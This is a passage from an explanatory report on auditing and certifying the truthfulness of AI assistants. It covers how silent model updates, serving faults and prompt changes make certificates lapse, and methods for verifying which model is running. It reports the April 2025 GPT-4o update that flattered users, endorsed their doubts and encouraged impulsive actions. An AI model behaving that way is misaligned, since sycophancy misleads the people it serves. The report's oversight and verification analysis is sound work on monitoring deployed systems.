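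Their timetable is also more demanding than ISO's. Each finding would come with explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when a key one no longer held. Auditors would periodically assess slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, review major releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and use automated monitoring to detect changes in a hosted model's behaviour or configuration. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days. If audits were only annual, a developer releasing models at that pace would put out about three between them.

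Gomez and colleagues propose an audit team that reports directly to the developer's board. They compare audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of the company's governance. They judge that findings about the model become outdated fastest and cost the most to obtain, while findings about governance last longest and cost the least. These are judgements about catastrophic risks, not measurements, but the same trade-off probably applies to truthfulness. A finding that a company requires a test before every release may hold for years, but it doesn't show what the result of the next test will be.

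An internal audit can't serve as a certificate, because a certificate comes from a third party. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. An internal team could still keep the records an external auditor needs, including tests the developer would rather not publish.

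State AI bills differ in what they regulate. Illinois's SB 315 applies to developers. Under the version of California's SB 813 debated in spring 2025, private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications, and a company sued over an injury could have cited the certificate in its defence. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would have made auditors enrol with the state before carrying out AI audits required by state law. Neither Californian bill set a maximum rate of false statements.

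### Three layers of audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining audits of the technology provider's governance, the model before release, and the applications that companies build on it. Its application layer differs from the system level that Gomez and colleagues describe, which is mainly a developer's security and monitoring. The table applies the three layers to the pharmacy's assistant.

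| Layer | What the auditor examines | What the audit can show about truthfulness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The provider's policies, responsibilities and records | Whether the provider tests for false statements, records its changes and acts on bad results | How often any particular system states falsehoods |
| Model | The provider's model before release | Weak subjects and faults that many applications could share | The effects of the chain's prompt, leaflets and tools |
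| Application | The assistant as customers use it | The falsehood rate for the tested configuration and questions | Whether the provider will change the model next month |

Mökander and colleagues listed truthfulness among the properties to check in the model, along with performance, robustness and information security. The later evidence on web search and system prompts is a reason to check it in the application too. Their governance audits focus on the technology provider, but the pharmacy chain writes the system prompt and chooses the leaflets, so an auditor would have to examine the chain's procedures as well as the provider's.

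The scheme is valuable because auditors at one layer can use findings from another. The laboratory testing the assistant can start from the model's known weak subjects. It can also tell the provider about any wrong dose that comes from the model's memory, and a governance auditor can later check whether the provider corrected it. This requires the provider's cooperation, which a small chain can't insist on by itself, but a certifier could make cooperation a condition of the provider's own certificate.

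### How a process certificate could shorten tests

A laboratory that already has good evidence about a company's releases needs less evidence about the next one. Let β be the probability, before testing, that a new release exceeds the certified limit. If the laboratory passes a release only when it finds no false answers, then

P(over the limit, given a pass) = β × p₁ ÷ (β × p₁ + (1 − β) × p₂),

where p₁ is the chance that a release over the limit passes and p₂ is the chance that an acceptable one does.

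Suppose the limit is 1% false answers, and bad releases answer 3% of questions falsely while good ones answer 0.1% falsely. The chance of passing n questions without a false answer is p₁ = 0.97ⁿ for a bad release and p₂ = 0.999ⁿ for a good one. If one release in five is bad, the laboratory needs 109 questions without a false answer to bring the chance that a passed release is bad below 1%. If one in fifty is bad, it needs only 24. The saving in questions shrinks if bad releases are only slightly over the limit, because a short test can barely distinguish them from good ones.

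An auditor has to estimate β from a record of a company's past releases and their test results, not from its procedures. By the formula for repeated training runs, a company needs 149 releases in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that β is at most 2%. A model developer that released every 110 days would take about 45 years. The pharmacy chain updates its documents weekly, so it could finish in under three years. But with 300 answers to judge per release, at three minutes each, its pharmacists would spend more than 2,200 hours on the work. A vendor that supplies similar assistants to many pharmacies could assemble the record much faster and spread the cost among them.

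The process audit helps establish whether the record applies to the next release. The auditor can check that the vendor reported both its failed and successful releases, used the same procedure for every customer, and hasn't since replaced the people or tests the record depended on. The calculation fails if the vendor has discarded its bad results, or if the next release involves a different kind of change, such as a new model when the record covers only leaflet updates.

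A certificate based on the shorter test should also disclose that basis, because the claim of 1% depends on the company's record. By itself, a run of 24 answers without a falsehood shows only that the falsehood rate is below about 12%, at 95% confidence, and a release with a rate of 8% would pass such a test about one time in seven. Under Regulation No. 156, existing vehicle approvals remain valid when a manufacturer's process certificate expires. A truthfulness certifier could follow the same rule for systems that passed a full test. But if an auditor found that a company had falsified its record, the certifier would have to withdraw every certificate that relied on the shorter test.

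## How do certificates become invalid without notice?

A certificate becomes invalid when its claim is no longer true of the system people are using, which can happen even if the holder has changed nothing. The pharmacy chain might display a certificate dated 1 March for an assistant that answers differently by 1 April, and neither the chain nor its customers would necessarily know. There are four possible causes.

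| Cause | Example in the pharmacy's case | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| The name points to a new model | The provider moves the alias that the assistant uses to a newer version | The provider, and the chain if it reads the provider's announcements |
| The provider runs the same model differently | The provider moves the model to other hardware or stores it at lower precision | Usually only the provider |
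| Another part of the application changes | An employee edits the system prompt, or the provider adds a filter | Whoever made the change |
| The world changes | A regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, but the assistant still gives the old one | Anyone who follows the subject |

The first three change the configuration s in the falsehood rate F(s, D). The last leaves s alone and changes which answers are true.

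Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, explain why such changes also matter to experienced users. People who work with an AI system gradually learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. They use the term "update opacity" for cases where even an expert can't tell why the updated system answers the same question differently.

### A new model under an old name

Providers publish aliases so that customers get improvements without changing their own software. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Anthropic and Google also document that their aliases move to newer versions.

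A version number in a name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) notes a Google changelog entry from 8 October 2026, which announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google had withdrawn the old model, customers would have noticed because their software would have stopped working. The redirection kept the software running, so customers who didn't read the changelog could have gone on citing test results for a model they no longer used.

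Names in consumer products identify a particular model even less reliably. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in ChatGPT, each involving new training and all released under the same name. OpenAI began rolling out one of these updates on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" had talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again.

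OpenAI hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Its test results had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

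OpenAI's account concerns flattery rather than falsehood and gives no factual error rates, but it shows that in April 2025 the company used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. A version that made more false statements could therefore have reached users even if the tests had detected the increase. OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to stop a release.

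An update to the free version of ChatGPT in October 2026 did increase factual errors. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna there on 7 October and updated it on 29 October to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own safety report puts the new version's error rate above the old one's on all six measures, though still below that of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for HealthBench, where the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on a harder set of questions. Answers became about 12% shorter, which may have contributed to the errors, since Giskard had earlier found that requests for brevity make most models less reliable. However, OpenAI changed the tone as well as the length.

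OpenAI published the date of this update and the results, but a certificate that named only "GPT-6 Luna" would still have stopped describing the version in use after just 22 days. This would also have mattered to some paying customers, because Plus and Pro subscribers get GPT-6 Luna when they reach the message limit for their usual model.

### The same model on different servers

A provider can change a model's answers without changing its weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's serving systems that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16%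 in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The other two faults began in late August and affected how the model chose words. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other, in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's TPU chips, sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5, but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

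Anthropic counted affected requests and not false answers, so the effect on truthfulness is unknown. An invented example shows how much the share of misdirected requests could matter. Suppose a model answers 0.5% of questions falsely on the right servers and 5% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate is

0.992 × 0.5% + 0.008 × 5% = 0.54%.

If 16% do, it is

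0.84 × 0.5% + 0.16 × 5% = 1.22%.

The model would stay within a 1% limit early in August and exceed it at the end of the month. Some users would fare much worse than the average. Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up questions to the server that had handled the first one, so a customer who started on a wrong server would probably have stayed there for the rest of the conversation.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, Anthropic announced in its incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes.

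Several companies, known as hosts, often offer the same model, and the faults also affected customers differently depending on which host they used. Misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, compared with the 16% Anthropic reported for the worst hour. A laboratory that ran its tests through Vertex AI that month would almost certainly have seen nothing unusual.

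Some differences between hosts are deliberate and last much longer. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model) does not. Together AI runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, while Groq offers the same model without disclosing its precision. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts they examined that published the precision of individual models. Hosts also withdraw models at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days.

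Abraham and Bucknall compared the hosts' documentation but didn't test their answers. Still, two 4-bit versions of one model scored almost 20 points apart on joined statements in Fu and colleagues' experiments, so a certifier has good reason to name the host on a certificate. If a laboratory tests a model on one host and a customer uses it on another, the certificate may be wrong for that customer from the day it is issued.

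### Changes in the rest of the application

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It explained this in a message in the product and reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it released a change meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program keep discarding reasoning on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

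The third change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to keep its final replies to 100 words unless a task required more detail, and to write even less between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Broader tests were run later, and one showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the sentence on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of the program from the public, which helped to hide the problems.

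These results concern coding, not truthfulness, but they illustrate why it matters what a certificate covers. A certificate for Opus 4.6 as accessed through the API would have remained accurate throughout. For most of the seven weeks, a certificate for Claude Code would have described a configuration that most people were not using. A pharmacy might also write a similar instruction about length without thinking much about it.

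Users' complaints drew attention to the problem in both of Anthropic's episodes, but complaints can also increase when a system has stayed the same. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reports on a study of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pairs of unchanged models. The researchers attribute this to people having become used to better systems. A rise in complaints is a good reason to repeat a fixed set of questions, but it doesn't by itself prove that anyone changed the model.

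### True answers that become false

A system can also become less truthful without anyone changing it. A model trained before April 2025, with no access to the web, will probably say that Francis is the pope. That answer became false when he died that month.

A fixed snapshot prevents a new model from invalidating the certificate, but it makes this problem worse because the provider no longer corrects the model's knowledge. Ferrario and Hatherley make a similar point when they reject stopping updates altogether, because a system gradually loses its fit with a changing environment. They don't measure how quickly this happens, and the speed must vary a great deal between subjects, since facts such as opening hours change more often than facts about physics.

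A simple model shows what a certifier would need to know. Let F₀ be the falsehood rate on the day of the test, and λ the share of true answers that become outdated each month. If the system never changes and its false answers stay false, the rate after t months is

F(t) = F₀ + (1 − F₀) × (1 − (1 − λ)ᵗ).

Suppose F₀ is 0.5% and the limit is 1%. If 0.1% of the true answers become outdated each month, the assistant exceeds the limit in the sixth month and reaches about 1.7% after a year. If only 0.02% become outdated each month, it stays within the limit for just over two years. A laboratory could estimate λ without running the assistant, by counting how many of the right answers to its old test questions have changed.

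The pharmacy chain can replace an outdated leaflet in minutes, far less time than retraining a model takes, but the chain has to know that the advice has changed. When retrieval finds no relevant leaflet, the assistant may also fall back on what the model learned in training, which could be years old.

### Repeating an audit after a year

Chen, Zaharia and Zou published the best-known early study of changes in hosted models in 2023. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions in March and June of that year and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them.

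The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. The mathematics test asked whether numbers were prime but included only primes, so a model that switched from almost always answering "prime" to almost always answering "not prime" would appear to have lost an ability it never had. The change would still matter for a truthfulness certificate, because the later answers to those questions were false, but a test that also included composite numbers could have shown a much smaller change in accuracy. Other models may change little. Facchini cites a 2025 study in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers to tests of 18 biases in managers' decisions.

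Facchini's own study examines how such changes affect an audit that someone already relies on. It measures bias, not truthfulness. In each test, a language model read a pitch for a new company and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. Each run covered 216 combinations, repeated 25 times, for 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the tests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

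Only one of the four models in the first round, a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. The snapshot is meant to stay fixed. Facchini sent it identical prompts both times and compared the amounts it gave to founders from elite universities, such as Harvard, with the amounts for founders from less prestigious ones, such as the University of Utah.

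The study reports this gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual amounts vary. In 2025, founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. In 2026, the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37, about four fifths of the 2025 value.

The strength of the evidence for that fall depends on the statistical test. If each call counts as a separate observation, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study used only 36 founder names, and the evidence was too weak to show whether the fall would also appear with other names. The evidence for a wider change is stronger. The nine effects Facchini measured, including those of gender and national origin, together differed between the two years even on the stricter test (p = 0.005). For example, the model favoured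 founders with French names over those with White American names in 2025 (d = 0.30), but this preference had disappeared a year later. When Facchini repeated the measurements after another five weeks, the effect of an elite university had barely changed, at 0.38.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused the change. The company says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the output of an unchanged model, but Facchini found no record of a specific change to GPT-4.1. An outsider can't tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI ran the same model differently or served a different model under the same name. Facchini also didn't record which model the API reported using in 2025, so the only evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the program that made the calls. The study covers one kind of task, and Facchini developed most of the hypotheses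 after collecting the data for the first two rounds.

Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster. Its d rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the API returned the same model name both times. With only two runs, Facchini couldn't determine whether this was a lasting change or ordinary variation. A certifier that tested a system once and found a different falsehood rate a month later would face the same uncertainty, which is a reason to repeat the first test before issuing a certificate.

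### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the public documents of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model. The table shows the minimum notice each promises before withdrawing an ordinary released model, and what happened to the models in the study.

| Provider or host | Stated minimum notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | It gave 3 months' notice that GPT-4.1 would shut down in January 2027 |
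| Mistral | 6 months | It gave 3 months' notice before retiring Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 remained available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | It removed DeepSeek V3.1 from its shared service and published only the date of removal |
| Google | None stated | It gave about 3.5 months' notice before shutting down Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice that their own policies call for. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't say whether either applied. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay stable, and all reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. The promises of notice mostly appear in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private.

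By comparison, New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. A truthfulness certificate valid for that long would outlast every notice period in the table. The pharmacy chain could learn in January that its model will be withdrawn in March, even though its certificate runs until December.

Notice of withdrawal doesn't cover smaller changes either. Four of the providers offer names for fixed versions, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model itself will not change. Even that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings, so it wouldn't have covered the misdirected requests of August 2025. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter, which a certificate naming only the weights would not have covered.

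One person classified the 43 passages behind these findings, with help from a language model, so nobody has measured whether another reader would classify them the same way. Readers can, however, easily check the notice periods against the providers' pages.

### Auditing a whole class of models

Facchini proposes auditing classes of models instead of single ones. An auditor would test the same property across a provider's successive models, and the result would still hold after any one of them was replaced. Facchini's study offers some support for this idea. Founders from elite universities received more money in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across five providers. When Facchini tested six models on six different pitches, the advantage was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini attributes it to similar training data.

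A limit in a truthfulness certificate depends on the size of an effect, not just its direction. The advantage was present in all sixteen of those runs, but d ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Knowing that every model from a provider sometimes accepts a false premise would help the pharmacy chain choose its test questions, but the chain still wouldn't know whether the next model does so in 1% of cases or 5%.

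A new model can also show the same fault in a different place. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more than the others. Its 2026 successor narrowed that gap to €9,403, but the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points in favour of elite founders. A certifier who tracked a single measure of truthfulness across a class of models could similarly mistake a shifted fault for an improvement. For instance, a new version might state fewer falsehoods in total but more of them about drug interactions.

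By the formula for repeated training runs, if 22 versions in a row passed the same truthfulness test, we could be 90% confident that at most 10% of versions fail it. But few providers release 22 comparable versions before changing how they build them, and successive models aren't independent samples from a fixed process, which the formula assumes they are. A class audit is therefore better suited to warning customers about shared weaknesses than to keeping a limit in force after a model changes.

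### Linking published results to the running model

A customer who reads every announcement still needs to know whether the provider's published results describe the model the customer is using. To examine whether outsiders can establish this, Abraham and Bucknall applied their Silent Updates Scorecard to nine providers and seven hosts, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The scorecard has 29 questions about version names, announcements, withdrawals, safety evaluations and related matters, plus four for hosts.

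| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety evaluations | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can choose | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that its aliases currently use | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to tie an API response to an evaluation | 0 |

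Anthropic is the only provider that names the tested snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. Some of the figures in its reports are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so they don't all describe the model customers receive.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 follows the more common practice of not identifying which snapshot produced its results. The card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The results include the rates of false claims with and without web search compared in an earlier section, so a company using the dated snapshot can't confirm that those rates were measured on it.

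Chatbot users know even less. Seven of the nine providers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of those seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using at any given time. A laboratory could test a snapshot through the API without learning whether chatbot users were getting the same one.

OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. Only one author assigned the scores, though the other then checked the evidence for each. The scores measure only what providers make public, so a provider with a low score may still keep excellent internal records, which a certifier could ask to see under a confidentiality agreement.

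Outsiders who run their own tests may breach the providers' terms of service. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these restrictions could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. A certifier that intends to keep testing a hosted model after issuing a certificate should therefore get the provider's written permission first.

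## How can anyone check that the running system is the certified one?

A customer who sees a certificate on the pharmacy's website would want to know whether the assistant answering her is the one the laboratory tested. For such a check, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) requires a claim about a system to be "bound", meaning that a later party can recover the tested configuration from the identifier in the claim. The identifier has to lead to the same configuration throughout the period, region and group of users the claim is meant to cover.

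A truthfulness certificate means that a laboratory tested a configuration and found its falsehood rate below the limit, and that the name on the certificate still refers to that configuration. If the name no longer does, the test result may be correct, but nobody can use it. A second laboratory that repeats the test and gets a worse result then can't tell whether the first laboratory made a mistake or someone changed the assistant.

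### OpenAI's system fingerprint

The most detailed identifier that Ristea and Mavroudis found in a commercial service was OpenAI's "system_fingerprint", a code the API returns with each response, which OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They always sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account, so the variation in the codes had to come from OpenAI's side.

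| Model name | Distinct codes | Share of the most common code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, snapshot of May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1, snapshot of April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1, alias | 223 | 7.2% |

Four of the six names are dated snapshots. Even for the steadiest one, if a certificate had named the most common code, more than four fifths of the responses would not have matched it.

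An auditor could have used the codes to tell some snapshots apart, but not to establish that one of them had stayed the same. The gpt-4o alias shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The May and November snapshots shared no codes with any other model name. OpenAI has since marked the field containing the codes as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't include it.

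A changed code doesn't prove that the system's behaviour changed. The request may have reached another group of servers that answers in practically the same way. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code depends on, and Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes but did not compare answers.

### Proofs that need the provider's help

A cryptographic hash is a short string that software computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A laboratory that certifies an open model can print the hash of the tested weights on the certificate. A company that runs the model on its own computers can then hash its copy and compare the two strings. If the developer also signs the hash with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from the developer.

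A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that the running program loaded that file or that the operator added no adapter. The pharmacy chain could also hash its system prompt and leaflets, but only someone with access to those files could check the hashes. Hashes help least with hosted models. Customers never see the weights, so a provider could publish the correct hash and run different weights.

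Attested hardware addresses this problem. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the computer's owner can't secretly alter what runs inside it. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a provider could use one:

1. The provider starts the model inside the protected area and commits to the weights and serving configuration.
2. The hardware issues an attestation report, which ties a signing key to that particular software, configuration and hardware.
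3. The system signs each answer with the key.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the report with the one that the laboratory recorded during its test.

If the check succeeds, the customer knows, without seeing the weights, that the answer came from the configuration in the report. The proof covers only what runs inside the protected area. The pharmacy chain's own server adds the system prompt and the leaflets before a question reaches the provider, and a filter may change the reply on its way back. The chain could run this software in a protected area too and obtain a second report, but neither report would show whether a leaflet was out of date.

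The method also depends on the provider to set up the hardware honestly. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. They add that running it at commercial scale would take considerable engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI services. Every change, even a harmless software patch, also produces a different report. A certificate would therefore need a list of accepted reports, and the laboratory would have to decide which new ones to add.

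Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of protected hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. For each answer, it computes a proof that the committed model produces that answer from a certain input. The customer's software can check the proof without learning the weights. The provider can also prove that its settings stayed within declared limits.

The obstacle is the amount of computation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that one such system, zkLLM, needs several minutes to prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, and that the proof is about 200 kilobytes. A customer asking about ibuprofen won't wait that long, though a certifier might ask for proofs of a small random sample of answers. TOPLOC needs much less computation because it uses hashes that tolerate small numerical differences,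 but it still requires the provider's cooperation.

A zero-knowledge proof covers the model's calculation but not where its input came from. If the chain's server supplied an outdated leaflet, the provider could still prove that the certified model had produced the wrong dose from it.

### Comparing answers from outside

The pharmacy chain can't make its provider adopt any of these techniques, but it can send the same prompts repeatedly and look for changes in the answers. Answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Its internal numbers also shift slightly, depending on how many requests the provider processes together and which processor handles them. Auditors therefore compare two samples of answers and calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

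Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a service either with a trusted copy of the model or with an earlier sample from the same service. In their main experiments, both sides continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens, about ten times each. The similarity of two continuations of the same passage is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

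D = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If both samples come from the same model, answers are about as similar across samples as within them, so D is close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, software shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates D each time.

Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With ten answers per passage, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time after a single pass through them, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia. This agrees with the earlier evidence that fine-tuning affects answers far from its subject. In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering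 Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had published. Some differed more than another model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later applied the same test to smaller models compressed to 8 bits. It detected the compression less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, the rate that false alarms alone would produce. Software they trained to recognise the writing of compressed models did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name didn't help either, because a system prompt could make Google's Gemma identify itself as Llama.

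An undetected compression may be harmless, but after Fu and colleagues' results on 4-bit models a certifier can't assume that it is.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some APIs also report log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. They contain much more information than the chosen word. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team sent the single letter "x", asked for one token of output, and averaged each candidate token's log probability over repeated requests. Their statistic is

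S = the average, over all candidate tokens, of |mean log probability in sample A − mean log probability in sample B|,

and they again used shuffling to judge whether S was larger than chance would allow.

The log-probability method reached an AUC of 0.915 on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, meaning that it gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5. Model equality testing reached 0.670, and a set of 100 algebra questions from MMLU reached 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions. The log-probability method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but LoRA adapters were harder for every method to detect because they changed the weights far less.

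The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (particular models at particular hosts) every hour for more than four months in 2025. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody knows how many were real. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, and two others, xAI and Fireworks, didn't reply. In one case the displayed tokens changed but the probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts numbers to text.

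None of the suspected changes involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those endpoints was a GPT-4o snapshot whose fingerprint code took 129 values in two months the following spring. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that codes can change much more often than behaviour does. Facchini's measurements of GPT-4.1 show a change between September 2025 and September 2026. The monitoring may have missed it because it ended too early or because the change fell below the alarm threshold, which was deliberately high.

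The main drawback is that many APIs don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than sixty providers, returned them. Anthropic's API didn't offer them when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to get similar sensitivity from ordinary text. Their method uses border inputs, which are prompts on which two possible next tokens nearly tie. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by g, and T is the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, then

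probability of the leading token ÷ probability of the other = e^(g/T).

Suppose two tokens tie, so each appears half the time, and an update then raises one token's score by 0.01. At T = 1, that token's share rises only to 50.25%. At T = 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so an auditor who had been getting a mixture of two replies would now almost always get the same one. On a prompt without a near tie, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature.

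Auditors find these border inputs by sending many short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce different replies. The researchers found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. With five border inputs and three replies to each, the method reached an AUC of about 0.9 for $2.20 a year, again with hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing, the next best method, cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

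In the simplest case, where two tokens still tie exactly, three replies to a prompt will all be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four. That false alarm rate is too high to base an accusation on a single prompt, but all five prompts would do this by chance in only about one check in a thousand. In a live trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight shifts in 23 days, counting only those that lasted at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection from an old Mistral model to a newer and quite different one.

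### Telling a new model from a new prompt

An alarm from these tests doesn't reveal what changed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish a change of model from a change of system prompt in *AgentProv*. They offered models several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded which one each model picked. To compare two systems, they calculated the share of times each system picked each tool, then summed the squared differences between those shares. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms in 36 comparisons of a model with itself.

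They then changed only the system prompt in five models. Their test wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 cases, compared with 10 of 15 for model equality testing and 8 of 15 for another text-based method. Even a system prompt of a single space made model equality testing reject three of the five models.

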